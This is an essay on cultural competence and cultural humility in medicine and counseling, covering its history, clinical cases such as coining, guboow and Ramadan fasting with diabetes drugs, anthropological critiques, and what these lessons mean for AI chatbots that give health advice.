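# Cultural competence and cultural humility in medicine and counseling: lessons for AI advisers

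## How medicine and counseling came to train advisers about culture

Cultural competence is the knowledge, attitudes and skills that let a professional or institution serve people of different cultures well. American health and counseling professions have taught it under that name since around 1990. Since 1998, many of their teachers have preferred a rival idea, cultural humility, which is the continuing practice of examining oneself critically, asking people what matters to them, and correcting imbalances of power.

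Both ideas are meant to help doctors and counselors work with people whose beliefs about illness, family or duty they do not share. A patient may think, for example, that her eldest son should hear her diagnosis before she does. The doctor can guess her beliefs from the group she seems to belong to, ask her about them, or ignore the difference and proceed as with anyone else. The guess may be wrong, and questions take time and sometimes offend. If the doctor ignores the difference, the doctor's own customs usually decide the matter without anyone noticing.

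The same problem now arises for AI advisers, meaning language models (usually chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude) that give people medical, personal or moral advice.

### Culture, ethnicity, generalization, stereotype

*Towards a Culturally Competent System of Care* (Cross, Bazron and colleagues, 1989), the monograph that gave cultural competence its name, used a working definition of culture as the whole pattern of behavior of a racial, ethnic, religious or social group, including its beliefs, customs, values, institutions and ways of communicating. Ethnicity is narrower and means membership in a group whose members trace themselves to common ancestors and usually share a history, language or homeland. A person can have one ethnicity and several cultures in the monograph's sense. For example, a Korean American surgeon may belong to a Korean family, a Presbyterian church and the surgical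 profession, which has its own customs about pain and about who gives orders.

A generalization is a belief about what is common in a group, and it becomes a stereotype when someone treats it as a settled fact about a particular member. The standard teaching example appears in *The Challenge of Serving and Working with Diverse Populations in American Hospitals*, a training text on the University of New Mexico's health sciences site. A Mexican patient needed surgery, and her nurse wanted to phone the husband. The physician thought the call was unnecessary because he was sure the patient would sign the consent form once he explained the situation. The nurse phoned anyway. The patient then refused to sign until her husband came, and he arrived just in time to persuade her. The surgery succeeded.

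The nurse held a generalization about who makes decisions in traditional Mexican households, and she used it when she decided to phone the patient's husband. The text describes a stereotype as "an end point", so she would have been stereotyping if she had accepted the husband's consent and never given his wife the form. The story is limited evidence because a trainer chose it and the nurse's guess was right. The same call would have left a patient worse off if she had left her husband or did not want him told.

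The North Carolina Medical Board's *Take time to be culturally competent* gives physicians much the same rule. They may use what they have learned about a culture to focus on what a patient might believe, but they should not assume the patient believes it. It often helps to ask the patient about food, family, beliefs and health practices. The writer then recommends two handbooks of cultural differences, though a busy reader of such a handbook may forget the rule. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (2025) argues that sorting people into categories is often useful, but that it does harm when people forget how much detail a category leaves out and judge confidently from it.

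Fear of stereotyping can also lead doctors to ignore cultural differences. *Cultural competency training of GP Registrars*, an Australian study, collected the views of family doctors in Western Sydney who supervise trainees. Many preferred to explore what mattered to the individual patient over time instead of bringing prior knowledge of the patient's culture into the consultation. They thought this protected against stereotyping and was the only practical approach in an area with so many cultures. But the fear of stereotyping sometimes overshadowed this exploration. A doctor who means to ask about a patient's culture may hold back because they are nervous about how the question will sound.

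### From a children's program to a general requirement

Terry Cross, who directed an Indian child welfare institute in Portland, Oregon, wrote the 1989 monograph with three colleagues for a program of the US National Institute of Mental Health. It covered only services for severely emotionally disturbed children in four groups: African Americans, Asian Americans, Hispanic Americans and Native Americans. Cross and his colleagues expected minorities to make up nearly 40 percent of the system's clients by 2000, and they thought the agencies were not ready. They applied the term cultural competence to whole systems and agencies, including their policies, as well as to individual professionals.

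The earlier work in their bibliography includes a 1968 study of cultural stereotyping among psychotherapists and several articles from the 1970s and 1980s on social work with particular peoples. In the preface, the project's coordinator, Marva Benjamin, called for "extreme caution" about stereotyping and told readers that the examples would not fit every member of a group. Critics later charged that cultural competence taught stereotypes, which its founders had tried to prevent.

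Derald Wing Sue, Patricia Arredondo and Roderick McDavis published a set of multicultural competencies for counselors in 1992 and urged the profession to adopt them as standards. In 1998 two physicians, Melanie Tervalon and Jann Murray-García, proposed cultural humility as a better aim for medical training than mastery of other people's cultures. In December 2000 the federal Office of Minority Health published national standards for culturally and linguistically appropriate services, which covered interpreters, translated documents and staff training.

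According to Jenks (2011), changes in the American population and wide differences in health between racial and ethnic groups drove these efforts. Advocates argued that barriers of culture and language kept some patients from good care. Focal Point's *Reflecting on Cultural Competence* (2002) reported that the 1989 model had already supplied the framework for numerous training efforts, though its subtitle called for "renewed urgency."

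Then lawmakers and accrediting bodies began to require the training. A 2005 New Jersey law required every physician to complete at least six hours of it before renewing a license, and several other states passed laws that required or strongly recommended it. By 2016, according to *The meanings of cultural competence in mental health* (Aggarwal, Cedeño and colleagues, 2016), American medical students and residents in every specialty had to take such training. The national associations of psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers recommended it for their members.

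It was less clear what exactly everyone now had to learn. Medicine had no agreed definition of culture, and hospital administrators carried out the requirement in different ways, from cheap celebrations of patients' festivals to the expensive hiring of translators. Aggarwal and colleagues ran separate discussion groups with administrators, clinicians and patients in the psychiatry department of one hospital in Queens, New York, and asked each group what cultural competence meant. Seven of nine administrators described group traits such as religion, language and heritage. One recalled staff meetings on what to do with Chinese patients and what to do with Koreans. Six of nine clinicians and seven of eight patients instead described care fitted to the individual. One patient, who described herself as mixed, complained of a therapist who wanted to talk only about her culture.

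The sample was 26 people in one department, and clinicians had referred the patients, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, the hospital's policies recommended person-centered care, and most of its clinicians' supervisors described a different approach.

### How many people ask an AI

None of these programs was designed for software, but many people now take health questions to it. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, including 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) reported a figure of 34% in June, but they asked whether people ever use chatbots for any of eight health reasons, so the difference between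 the two figures does not measure growth. KFF (2026) did measure growth by repeating a question, and found that 29% of US adults in May used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

People outside the United States also use AI for health advice. Edelman (2026), a public relations firm, surveyed 16,009 people in 16 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, and 35% said they use AI to manage their health or make decisions about it. Two-thirds of those users said they also talk to it about personal problems and emotions. The survey ran online, so it missed people without internet access, and the true share in the poorer countries is probably lower. By OpenAI's own count, more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT for health advice every day (Dodds, *Over 40 million are using ChatGPT for health advice, report finds*).

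Most people still look elsewhere first for health information. In Britain, only 8% of adults told YouGov in July 2026 that they go first to a standalone AI tool, about as many as go first to friends or family. But some people consult only the AI, so no clinician can notice if the AI misunderstood them. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) found that 15% of adults had asked a chatbot instead of contacting a family doctor or another public health service. Among people who had used AI for health advice, 21% had decided against seeking professional help because of something a chatbot told them. KFF found that 58% of Americans who asked AI about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, and that 42% of those who asked about mental health saw a professional.

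People who use chatbots for health in the United States come disproportionately from the groups that Cross and colleagues wrote about. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 56% of Asian Americans, 39% of Hispanic Americans and 35% of Black Americans use them this way, compared with 29% of white Americans, although the Asian figure covers only English speakers. KFF's March poll found no such difference for physical health, but 21% of Black adults and 19% of Hispanic adults had asked an AI about mental health, compared with 12% of white adults. Uninsured adults were about twice as likely as insured adults to have done so.

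### What an AI adviser can know about a user

A language model answers using associations it learned in training and the material that the chatbot product passes to it with the question. It can use information about a particular person only if that material includes it.

Some information about a user's background is in the message. The language is the plainest clue. Wording can help too, since someone who writes "paracetamol" probably does not live in the United States, where the drug is called "acetaminophen." A name may appear in a signature, a pasted letter or an account profile. Users also mention facts about themselves, such as their religion, a fast or their country of birth. In KFF's March poll, 41% of those who had used AI for health said they had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes. Many products also accept photographs and speech.

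Other clues come from outside the current conversation. Many chatbots keep notes from earlier sessions and insert them into later ones, so a chatbot can have a person's remark about church in March when that person asks about contraception in June. The company or hospital that deploys the model also writes standing instructions, which users normally do not see. These may name the country, the people expected to use the model or the tone to take.

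The best clue to a user's background is a fact they state, because they chose to give it. Other clues are weaker. Writing in Spanish narrows a person's origin only to about twenty countries, and a surname may come from a spouse. Stored notes can mix up two people who share an account. Users often ask on behalf of a parent or child, so even a correct inference about the writer may be wrong for the patient. The deploying company's instructions describe the customers it expects, and this user may not be one of them. Researchers call it implicit personalization when a model changes its answer because of what it infers from a name, wording or past conversations, and the user may never learn that this happened.

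*Cross-Cultural Medicine*, a guide for family physicians, advises them to watch for patients who nod without having understood, and for relatives who interpret and so learn what the patient might have kept private. A clinician who sees a patient hesitate can rephrase the question, but an AI adviser that works in text can't detect hesitation unless the user types some sign of it. Naheed Ali, a Florida physician interviewed in *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026), imagined a user typing that they are tired all the time and asking which supplements help. He expected the AI to list iron, B12 and vitamin D without raising the possibility of thyroid trouble, sleep apnea or depression. This is a doctor's prediction, not a test result, but the typed question does leave out a lot, including whether the user has been fasting for Ramadan.

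Seeing a patient also gives a physician more to misread. The same guide says that East Asians may smile from embarrassment and that South Asians wag their heads to show they are listening, but these are generalizations too and may not fit the next patient. *Implications of implicit stereotypes in nursing education*, a study of care in Poland, found that stereotypes attached most often to national origin, religion, appearance and language. Visible religious symbols prompted some of them, and weak Polish led to the assumption that a person understood little. A text-only adviser never sees a headscarf or a skin color, but it does see a user's grammar.

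People may also tell a chatbot what they would not tell a doctor. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 18% of US adults said they use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. But 26% of people who use chatbots for health said they would be not too or not at all comfortable sharing personal health information with one.

So not all of the professions' experience applies to AI advisers. Much of it depends on seeing the patient's face and meeting more than once. It also reflects a limit on how much one person can learn about other peoples, and that limit is much looser for a model trained on text from most of the world's literate societies. The hospital in Queens served an exceptionally mixed population, but it could find out who lived nearby. A single AI model may answer a widow in Jakarta and a student in Ohio in the same second, with only a few lines of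 text from each. Which lessons from medicine and counseling apply to an adviser in that position?

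## The case for learning about cultural groups

The founders of cultural competence thought that advisers should learn about the groups they serve. A kind and fair-minded professional who knows nothing about a group will still make mistakes with its members, often without noticing. The founders asked for much more than the lists of customs that critics later attacked.

### Good will without information

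Under Cross and colleagues' definition, an agency's behaviors, attitudes and policies must be "congruent," meaning they must fit together. For example, an agency may sincerely want to involve the family, but the policy will fail if staff take "family" to mean two parents and the client also includes grandparents and aunts.

They placed agencies on a continuum with six points:

1. Cultural destructiveness: the agency sets out to destroy a culture, as boarding schools for Native American children did.
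2. Cultural incapacity: the agency intends no such harm, but it assumes that the dominant group is superior and expects less of minority clients.
3. Cultural blindness: the staff believe that culture makes no difference and that the methods they use with the majority suit everyone.
4. Cultural pre-competence: the agency has noticed its weaknesses and tries something, such as hiring minority staff, but it may stop after one success or one failure.
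5. Cultural competence: the agency keeps examining itself, adding to its knowledge and changing its services to fit its clients.
6. Cultural proficiency: the agency also does research, develops new treatments and publishes the results.

The argument for knowledge rests mainly on the harm done by cultural blindness. Cross and colleagues granted that this outlook was well intended but judged that it made services nearly useless to all but the most assimilated clients. They cited foster care, where many states' licensing standards restricted extended families living in one home. An official could write such a rule without disliking anyone, just by picturing a family as two parents and their children. According to the monograph, culturally blind agencies lacked information and often had no way to get it.

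In the monograph, Cross and colleagues asked agencies to give their staff knowledge of family systems, values, history and etiquette. They considered it equally important to provide contacts and consultants in the community who could answer questions. They also wrote that nobody becomes competent by reading a book, attending a workshop or belonging to a minority, and they stressed that every minority group contains many subgroups. A trait list, a list of beliefs and customs that a professional uses as a guide to treating a group's members, would not have met their standard.

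### What a counselor should know, and what a hospital should

*Multicultural Counseling Competencies and Standards*, by Sue, Arredondo and McDavis, turned the idea into 31 requirements for individual counselors, arranged in a grid of nine cells. The table gives one or two examples from each cell.

| | Attitudes | Knowledge | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| The counselor's own assumptions | Recognizes the limits of their expertise | Knows how their own heritage shapes what they consider normal | Seeks training or advice, or refers the client to someone better qualified |
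| The client's view of the world | Is aware of their own stereotypes and negative reactions | Knows the group's history, and how culture may affect the way a disorder shows itself | Follows research on the group's mental health and meets its members outside work |
| Methods of helping | Respects religious beliefs and traditional helpers | Knows about family structures and about bias in psychological tests | Works in the client's language or finds a translator who knows the culture |

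Only 11 of the 31 requirements come under knowledge, and three of those concern the counselor's own heritage and effect on other people. Sue and colleagues still considered specific knowledge essential, because counselors who do not understand where a difference comes from are likely to see it as a fault in the client. For example, a client may suspect that his supervisor is treating him unfairly because of his race. A counselor who knows little about discrimination may record this suspicion as paranoia. Under the competencies, the counselor should help the client work out whether the problem comes from other people's racism.

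This model still shapes training. According to *Assessing counselor competence in working with gender nonconforming clients* (2026), the 2024 accreditation standards for American counseling programs require teaching on social and cultural diversity throughout the program, not just in a single course.

But a counselor's knowledge is of little use to a client who can't understand the counselor. Betancourt, Green and Carrillo therefore looked at the whole health system in *Cultural Competence in Health Care* (2002). They reviewed the literature, interviewed 37 experts, visited four programs, and divided cultural competence into three levels. *Defining cultural competence* (2003) uses the same levels but calls the middle one "structural."

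The organizational level concerns who leads and staffs health care. Minorities made up 28% of the American population at the time but only 3% of medical school faculty. The structural level covers the processes of care, such as interpreters, signs and consent forms. Betancourt and colleagues recommended on-site interpreters wherever a significant share of patients, such as 15%, had limited English. The clinical level is the meeting between patient and provider. At White Memorial Medical Center in Los Angeles, which Betancourt's team visited, new family medicine residents spent nearly 30 hours of their first month on cultural competence, including the work of traditional healers.

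Betancourt and colleagues insisted that courses describe ethnic groups without stereotypes. They also thought that ignorance causes stereotyping, since providers who overlook social and cultural factors may fall back on stereotypes. This is plausible, because a doctor who has learned nothing reliable about a group has still picked up something from films and colleagues. But it was more an argument than a finding, and they acknowledged that only a few studies had directly linked cultural competence to better care.

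### Bruises, pills and wind

Coining is the clearest example of what knowledge can add to good will. It is a healing practice from Southeast Asia and China, used for fevers, colds, headaches and pain. Its Vietnamese name, *cao gio*, means roughly "scratch out the wind." Someone spreads oil or balm on the skin and rubs it firmly with the edge of a coin or spoon until red or purple spots appear. This leaves long bruises, usually on the back, which fade within one or two weeks.

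Darsha and Cohen (2020), in *New Onset of Linear Purpura on the Back*, described a 45-year-old Vietnamese man who came to a skin clinic for a routine visit with lines of bruises in a pine tree pattern over both shoulder blades. The clinicians asked about the bruises and learned that his family doctor had rubbed his back with a coin the day before to treat a fever and sore throat. On a child, the same bruises can look like the marks of a beating. Darsha and Cohen warned that clinicians who do not recognize them may call child protective services before finding the real cause. Even a well-meaning doctor can make this mistake, because concern for the child is a reason to call.

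Knowledge of coining also affects treatment. People who have bleeding disorders or take blood thinners should avoid it, so a doctor who prescribes a blood thinner has a reason to ask about coining even when abuse is not suspected.

Doctors don't always need to have this knowledge themselves. Fisman, a Canadian public health physician, described a Cambodian man hospitalized with liver disease who had symmetrical dark spots on his abdomen and lines of bruises on his thighs. The marks puzzled the resident until the interpreter explained that the bruises came from coining and the spots from moxibustion, in this case the burning of small pieces of cloth on the skin. Doctors had thought the man was not taking his pills reliably, and Fisman noted that such marks may indicate a different view of Western medicine. This gave the resident something to ask about. The interpreter's help is also a good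 example of the community contacts that Cross and colleagues wanted agencies to have.

Religious fasting raises a similar problem with medication. During Ramadan, many Muslims eat and drink nothing from dawn to sunset. Sulfonylureas, a common class of diabetes pills, make the pancreas release insulin whether or not the patient has eaten, so a patient who takes the usual morning dose and then fasts may have dangerously low blood sugar by the afternoon. *A Population-Based Study of Diabetes and Its Characteristics During the Fasting Month of Ramadan in 13 Countries* (Salti et al., 2004) found that 79% of Muslims with type 2 diabetes fasted for at least 15 days of Ramadan. A doctor who knows this can raise the subject weeks ahead and change the drug, the dose or the timing. The doctor still has to ask, because about a fifth of those patients fasted less or not at all.

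Culture also affects how people describe distress. Some Cambodians have what they call *khyâl* attacks, or wind attacks. During an attack, a person feels dizzy, with a racing heart, an aching neck and ringing ears, and fears that a windlike substance is rising through the body with the blood and may stop the breath or enter the skull. Most of the symptoms are those of a panic attack. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has included *khyâl* attacks since 2013. A clinician who has never heard of them might order tests of the ears and neck, or might mistake the talk of wind for a delusion. Coining is a common remedy for the attacks, and its Khmer name, *kos kyal*, contains the same word for wind.

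### Two safeguards on cultural knowledge

A doctor who has learned about coining may see it where it isn't. *“Mimics” of Injuries from Child Abuse*, a review, cites a study of 2,890 children who doctors suspected had been physically abused. Almost 5% of them had something else that resembled abuse. Many of these cases were bone diseases, blood disorders or infections, so traditional healing can explain only a small share of suspicious injuries. A doctor who accepts a cultural explanation too quickly may send a child home to an abuser.

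The psychologist Stanley Sue, a brother of Derald Wing Sue, addressed this danger in *In Search of Cultural Competence in Psychotherapy and Counseling* (1998). He thought therapists needed specific knowledge of their clients' cultures and two skills to control how they used it. Scientific mindedness means treating a cultural explanation as a hypothesis, looking for ways to test it, and acting on the result. Dynamic sizing means knowing when to generalize from the group and when to treat the client as an individual.

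A Swiss case illustrates both skills. Lange-Herr, Rindlisbacher and colleagues (2021), in *Guboow*, described a two-and-a-half-year-old boy whose parents, of Somali origin, brought him to an emergency department with fever and weight loss soon after a stay in Somalia. He had seven small, round, symmetrically arranged scars on his abdomen and several line-shaped scars below the ribs. His parents said he had scratched himself and the round scars came from a scald, but the hospital's records showed a scald only on his right shoulder. The physicians suspected ritual abuse and informed child protective services.

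There was a third possibility besides accident and abuse. Healers in Somalia and neighboring countries practice what Somalis call *guboow*, burning the skin over a diseased body part in the belief that fire and disease cannot exist in the same body. Scientific mindedness means asking what evidence each explanation predicts. A splash of hot liquid would be unlikely to leave a symmetrical pattern. Guboow usually leaves scars of about the same age in one defined area, close to the diseased organ, and the family should be able to describe an illness and a healer. Child protective services questioned the family again, and the mother said that the boy's abdomen had been swollen and painful in Somalia. Pandemic travel restrictions kept her from returning to Switzerland, so she took him to a healer, who told her to wait outside. She heard the boy scream, went in and found that the healer had burned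 him.

This account matched the position and pattern of the scars, and the examination found no other signs of abuse. The match mattered because the parents' first explanation had been wrong, and it was stronger evidence than the mother's word or nationality alone would have been.

Dynamic sizing also matters when deciding what to expect of these parents. Generalizing from Somali practice was reasonable when looking for the cause of the scars, but it would have misrepresented the parents. The mother knew about therapeutic burning but had not known that healers used it on children. Both parents rejected what the healer had done and promised never to expose their son to it again. Child protective services judged the future risk to be low and did not report the case to the prosecutor. The cultural explanation established who had made the scars and why, but it did not make the burning acceptable.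 Lange-Herr and colleagues thought that burning a conscious two-year-old repeatedly, without his mother's informed consent, can count as child abuse.

Dynamic sizing is also useful in ordinary sessions. In the Queens hospital that Aggarwal and colleagues studied, one clinician made less eye contact with an Asian patient who found it difficult, until he became more comfortable. Another said that brief therapy was best for African Americans because they considered mental illness shameful. Both clinicians generalized, but the first also relied on a particular patient's reaction and was ready to adjust when it changed.

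### Adapting a treatment

Knowledge of a group sometimes leads therapists to change the treatment itself. According to a definition quoted in *The Etiopathogenic Mosaic of Suicidal Behaviour*, culturally specific therapies modify the process or content of psychotherapy to bring evidence-based practice closer to the patient's worldview. Bernal, Bonilla and Bellido (1995), in *Ecological Validity and Cultural Sensitivity for Outcome Research*, listed eight things a therapist can adapt: language, persons, metaphors, content, concepts, goals, methods and context.

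Adapting the language of therapy takes more than translation, because a literal rendering of "panic attack" may mean nothing to a patient who describes such attacks as wind. The therapist can draw metaphors from stories and images the patient already knows. Instead of aiming for independence from their parents, a patient may work on disagreeing with them respectfully. The therapist might also invite relatives to a session, or hold it in a church or temple.

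When therapists adapt a treatment for a cultural group, they keep the parts they believe produce the benefit. In standard cognitive behavioral therapy for panic, patients bring on a sensation they fear, such as dizziness, and learn that it does not lead to disaster. Hinton and colleagues (2005) kept this exercise in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive-Behavior Therapy for Cambodian Refugees with Treatment-Resistant PTSD and Panic Attacks*. The therapists also worked on the fear of rising wind, whereas many American patients with panic fear a heart attack. For relaxation, patients pictured a lotus flower turning in the wind on its stem.

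Therapists disagree about how much of a therapy they may change, because it is often unclear which parts produce the benefit. *Cultural suitability of schema therapy* reports interviews with clinicians who practice schema therapy, a treatment for emotional patterns that began in childhood. One tried to use the techniques exactly as designed, while another often adapted them and wondered whether she was doing the therapy wrong. An alternative is to start from the group instead of the standard treatment. *Revisioning Clinical Psychology* describes a model of therapy that Canadian researchers built from their own studies of Portuguese immigrants. This approach avoids the question of what to keep, but it takes years of research for each group.

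### Knowing enough to ask

Asking each person cannot always replace this learning, because a good question often depends on knowledge. Staff admitting a 17-year-old Vietnamese boy to a juvenile detention facility noticed lines of bruises on his back. When they asked about the bruises, he said he had no idea what had caused them, which made abuse look more likely. After someone described coining to him, he admitted that his mother had done it about four days earlier, when she found him unconscious from drugs and tried to help him breathe.

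People may leave something out to protect a relative, or not mention a home remedy because they don't think of it as medicine. Even *Cultural humility versus cultural competence* (1998), in which Tervalon and Murray-García proposed humility as the better aim, lists providers' lack of knowledge about patients' health beliefs among the barriers to good care.

A doctor could also ask every patient whether anyone at home has treated the problem. This is a good habit and requires no knowledge of Vietnam, but whoever wrote that question had to know that home treatments matter, and the doctor must still understand the answer. If a patient says "my mother scratched out the wind," a doctor who has never heard of coining may not know what that means. So an adviser needs some knowledge to ask well, though perhaps much less than a full account of each culture.

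For an AI adviser, the founders' position recommends broad and accurate knowledge of what people do about illness, food, family and distress, which the AI should use to form hypotheses about the person it is advising. Human professionals have always found this breadth difficult. *Training in Cultural Competence for Mental Health Care* (Raval, Gopal and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 800 students, teachers and practitioners in India and the United States and held discussion groups. Participants in both countries considered the size of the subject a challenge. The relevant knowledge differs by country. American courses concentrate on race and ethnicity, while in India the main divisions include religion, language, class and the difference between city and village. A language model can cover far more of this than any course, so gaps in its knowledge are harder to excuse.

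Suppose a teacher tells an AI that a pupil has parallel lines of bruises on his back, and asks what could have caused them. A useful answer would mention coining along with abuse and bleeding disorders. It would also say that the teacher still has a duty to report a reasonable suspicion of abuse, even if coining is possible, and that investigators should ask about home remedies. The AI can give this answer without knowing the pupil's ethnicity, because the pattern of the bruises is enough to suggest coining. Similarly, it can warn anyone who asks about a sulfonylurea that fasting while taking it is risky, whether or not the user seems to be Muslim.

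The knowledge also has to be right, which is harder for an AI adviser than for Fisman's resident, who had a Cambodian interpreter in the room. When a user mentions a practice the AI does not recognize, the AI should say so and ask what it involves. If the practice could affect the user's treatment, the AI should also suggest someone who can check, such as a pharmacist or a clinician who knows the community.

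## The charge that cultural competence teaches stereotypes

Critics of cultural competence say that it often leads professionals to stereotype patients, which its founders wanted to prevent. A professional who has taken a course about a group may confidently misjudge a patient from it, when knowing nothing might at least have left them unsure. Two cases illustrate this.

### A moaning patient and a father who missed appointments

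An African American nurse was looking after a middle-aged Latina woman a few hours after surgery. A Latino physician who came to consult noticed the patient moaning and remarked that she seemed to be in a great deal of pain. The nurse dismissed this, telling him that she had taken a course in cross-cultural medicine at nursing school and knew that Hispanic patients over-express their pain. The physician had a hard time changing her mind.

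Tervalon and Murray-García took this case from their own experience and used it in *Cultural humility versus cultural competence* to argue that a course can give people a false sense of security. Moaning is ordinarily a sign of pain, but the nurse took it as a sign of the patient's culture. Louder moaning would probably not have brought the patient relief, because it would have fitted the nurse's belief even better. Even if Hispanic patients did express pain more openly on average, the nurse still wouldn't have known how much pain this woman was in, and she could have asked her. Tervalon and Murray-García did not describe the course, so the teacher may have given a careful account that the nurse remembered crudely.

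The other case comes from Kleinman and Benson (2006), in *Anthropology in the Clinic*. A pediatrician in California asked a medical anthropologist for help with a Mexican man who had HIV and whose wife had died of AIDS a year earlier. Their four-year-old son also had the virus, but the father was not bringing him in regularly. The clinicians assumed that the father had a radically different, Mexican understanding of the illness. The anthropologist talked with him and found that he understood HIV and its treatment almost completely, largely thanks to a local organization for Mexican American patients. He was a very poorly paid bus driver who often worked late at night, and he didn't have time to bring the boy in as often as the doctors asked.

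The nurse had applied a particular belief about Hispanic patients. In the published account, the California clinicians don't seem to have had a particular Mexican belief in mind, but assumed there was one. This affected how they could help the boy, because clinicians who think a father misunderstands HIV will explain it to him again when he needs an appointment that fits around his shifts.

Critics chose both stories, so they can show how the mistake happens but not how often.

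### Five objections from anthropology

Many of the early criticisms came from anthropologists, who thought medicine was misusing the idea of culture it had borrowed from their discipline. They raised at least five objections, and some may apply to a particular course even if the others don't.

One criticism is that the training treats culture as fixed. Kleinman and Benson complained that cultural competence turns into "do's and don'ts" for each ethnic group, as if a clinician could master a people's beliefs like a technical skill. Their example of a trait list was "Chinese eat pork, Jews don't." But millions of Chinese people are vegetarians or Muslims, and one of the two writers was a Jew who loved pork. *Exploring the implicit meanings of 'cultural diversity'* (Zanting, Frambach and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 52 articles, nearly all from medical education journals between 2015 and 2022,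 and found that several approaches still treated culture as a fixed characteristic of the patient. Other articles in the same set attacked that view.

Even an up-to-date list would hide the variation within a group. *From “Lists of Traits” to “Open-Mindedness”* (Jenks, 2011) describes a class for medical interpreters in Southern California in which the Spanish speakers had to present their community's traditional health beliefs. Three interpreters from Mexico agreed to include *mal de ojo*, the evil eye, but disagreed about exactly what it was. A woman from Spain then explained that giving someone the evil eye requires bad intentions in Spain, while in Mexico a person can do it with good ones. An interpreter who had learned only one definition could have misinformed a doctor about what a patient feared.

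The bus driver's case illustrates another objection, that clinicians blame a patient's culture for problems that have other causes. Jenks often heard health workers talk about the "cultural beliefs" that kept people from following diabetes treatment, such as a belief among some Black patients that insulin causes blindness and amputations. The staff had learned to ask about such beliefs, but they lost interest once the patient agreed to take the insulin. Jenks thought they should have also asked why these patients knew so many people with badly controlled diabetes. A woman may wrongly believe that insulin causes amputations because she saw her uncle start it late and then lose a leg.

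Talk of culture can also hide differences in power. Jenks observed an exercise in which hospital employees circled words for their race, class, religion and sexual orientation. The exercise treated being poor as the same sort of fact as being Catholic. A medical student told her about a class discussion of why some groups have less health insurance. A classmate had asked why people would worry about insurance when they were trying to buy $300 wheel rims. Jenks pointed out that this remark was hard to challenge with what the course taught, because it could pass for a respectful observation that groups have different priorities.

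Tervalon and Murray-García cited firmer evidence on the same point. In one university emergency department, Latino patients with broken long bones were half as likely as white patients to receive pain relief, regardless of language or insurance. A follow-up study there found that physicians rated the pain of Latino and white patients equally. So the doctors do not seem to have misread Latino patients' pain, and teaching them how Latinos express pain would probably not have helped.

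The last objection is that medicine has a culture too, which the people who work in it seldom notice. Trainers in Jenks's study asked health workers what they did when they were ill. The workers mentioned cloves for toothache and whisky for sore throats, but nobody mentioned going to a doctor and asking for an antibiotic. The exercise was meant to show that everyone has a culture, but the participants took "culture" to mean whatever differed from standard medicine.

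### A table in a nursing textbook

In October 2017 social media users began to protest about a page in the Pearson textbook *Nursing: A Concept-Based Approach to Learning*. The page covered cultural differences in response to pain. According to *People Are Freaking Out Over 'Racist' Theories In Nursing Textbook* (2017), the page began by telling nurses to approach each client with cultural competence, then gave a list under six headings: Arabs/Muslims, Asians, Blacks, Jews, Hispanics and Native Americans.

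*Regarding the Pain of Others* (Harper's, 2018) reprinted some of the entries. According to them, Chinese clients might not ask for medication because they did not want to take the nurse away from more important work; Native Americans might pick a sacred number when asked to rate their pain; Jews might be vocal and demanding; and Black people believed that suffering was inevitable. Only some entries used the word "may," which is little help to a nurse who cannot tell whether it means one patient in ten or nine in ten.

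According to the textbook, Hispanic patients see pain as a punishment they must endure to enter heaven (quoted in The Jewish Chronicle's *Publisher says sorry over racist textbook*). A nurse who trusted this would expect a Hispanic patient to complain too little, whereas the nurse in Tervalon and Murray-García's case believed that Hispanic patients complain too much. Each generalization may fit some people, but a nurse cannot act on both with the same patient. Mic's *Pearson issues apology for publishing racist theories about treating pain* reported that Onyx Moore, whose Facebook post started the protest, also asked what a nurse should do with a patient who is Black and Jewish, or Black and Muslim.

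Pearson apologized within days. Tim Bozik, a senior executive, admitted in a video that the page had reinforced stereotypes (Jamaica Observer, 2017). The company removed the page from electronic, current and future editions, looked into recalling printed copies, and began checking its other nursing titles. In its written statement, Pearson still called cultural attitudes toward pain an important topic for medical programs.

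Clinicians can make the nurse's mistake without any textbook. *"Morbus Mediterraneus" and its impact on medical care in Germany* (Pérez Rosal, Faber and Williams, 2025) examines a mock diagnosis, roughly "Mediterranean disease," that some German health workers use for patients they think are exaggerating, typically women with roots in the Mediterranean or elsewhere abroad. The term is slang, so formal training can't be the only source of the belief. The paper also describes the case of Mirrianne Mahn, a German politician who was in the hospital with acute pain in 2020 and said her doctor told her that Black people could tolerate pain better. A patient may go without relief whether her doctor believes she exaggerates her pain or tolerates it well.

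### What a rule based on the average gets wrong

Jenks interviewed a medical student who was tired of being told not to stereotype. He thought you had to, and guessed that a stereotype might be wrong for 5% of a group but would be "dead on" for the other 95%. If he were right, the critics' point about variation would hardly matter in practice.

*Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) reports figures that can test his guess. The study surveyed 800 people aged 65 or older at 31 senior centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers who shared the respondent's background described a person with incurable cancer that had spread. They asked whether the physician should tell the patient about the cancer, whether the physician should say that the patient would probably die, and who should decide about life support.

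| Share who agreed | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient about the cancer | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| Tell the patient they will probably die | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| The patient should decide about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

The groups do differ. Ethnicity remained the main factor related to the answers after Blackhall and colleagues controlled for education, income, age and religion. A doctor who assumed everyone wants to hear bad news would misjudge many Korean Americans.

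But a doctor who followed the group average would misjudge nearly as many patients. The interviewers did not ask what respondents wanted for themselves, but suppose it matched what they thought right for patients in general. Telling every patient about the cancer would then go against the wishes of about 226 of the 800. Following the majority in each group would mean withholding the diagnosis only from Korean Americans, and would go against the wishes of about 214. It would spare 106 Korean Americans news they did not want, but would keep 94 others who wanted to know from learning that they had cancer. The difference of about 12 people is a very small gain for a rule that treats people differently by ethnicity.

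A rule based on a group's most common preference can be wrong for most of the group. Among Mexican Americans, 45% wanted the family to make decisions about life support and 41% wanted the patient to. A doctor who assumed that every Mexican American wanted the family to decide would be wrong more often than right.

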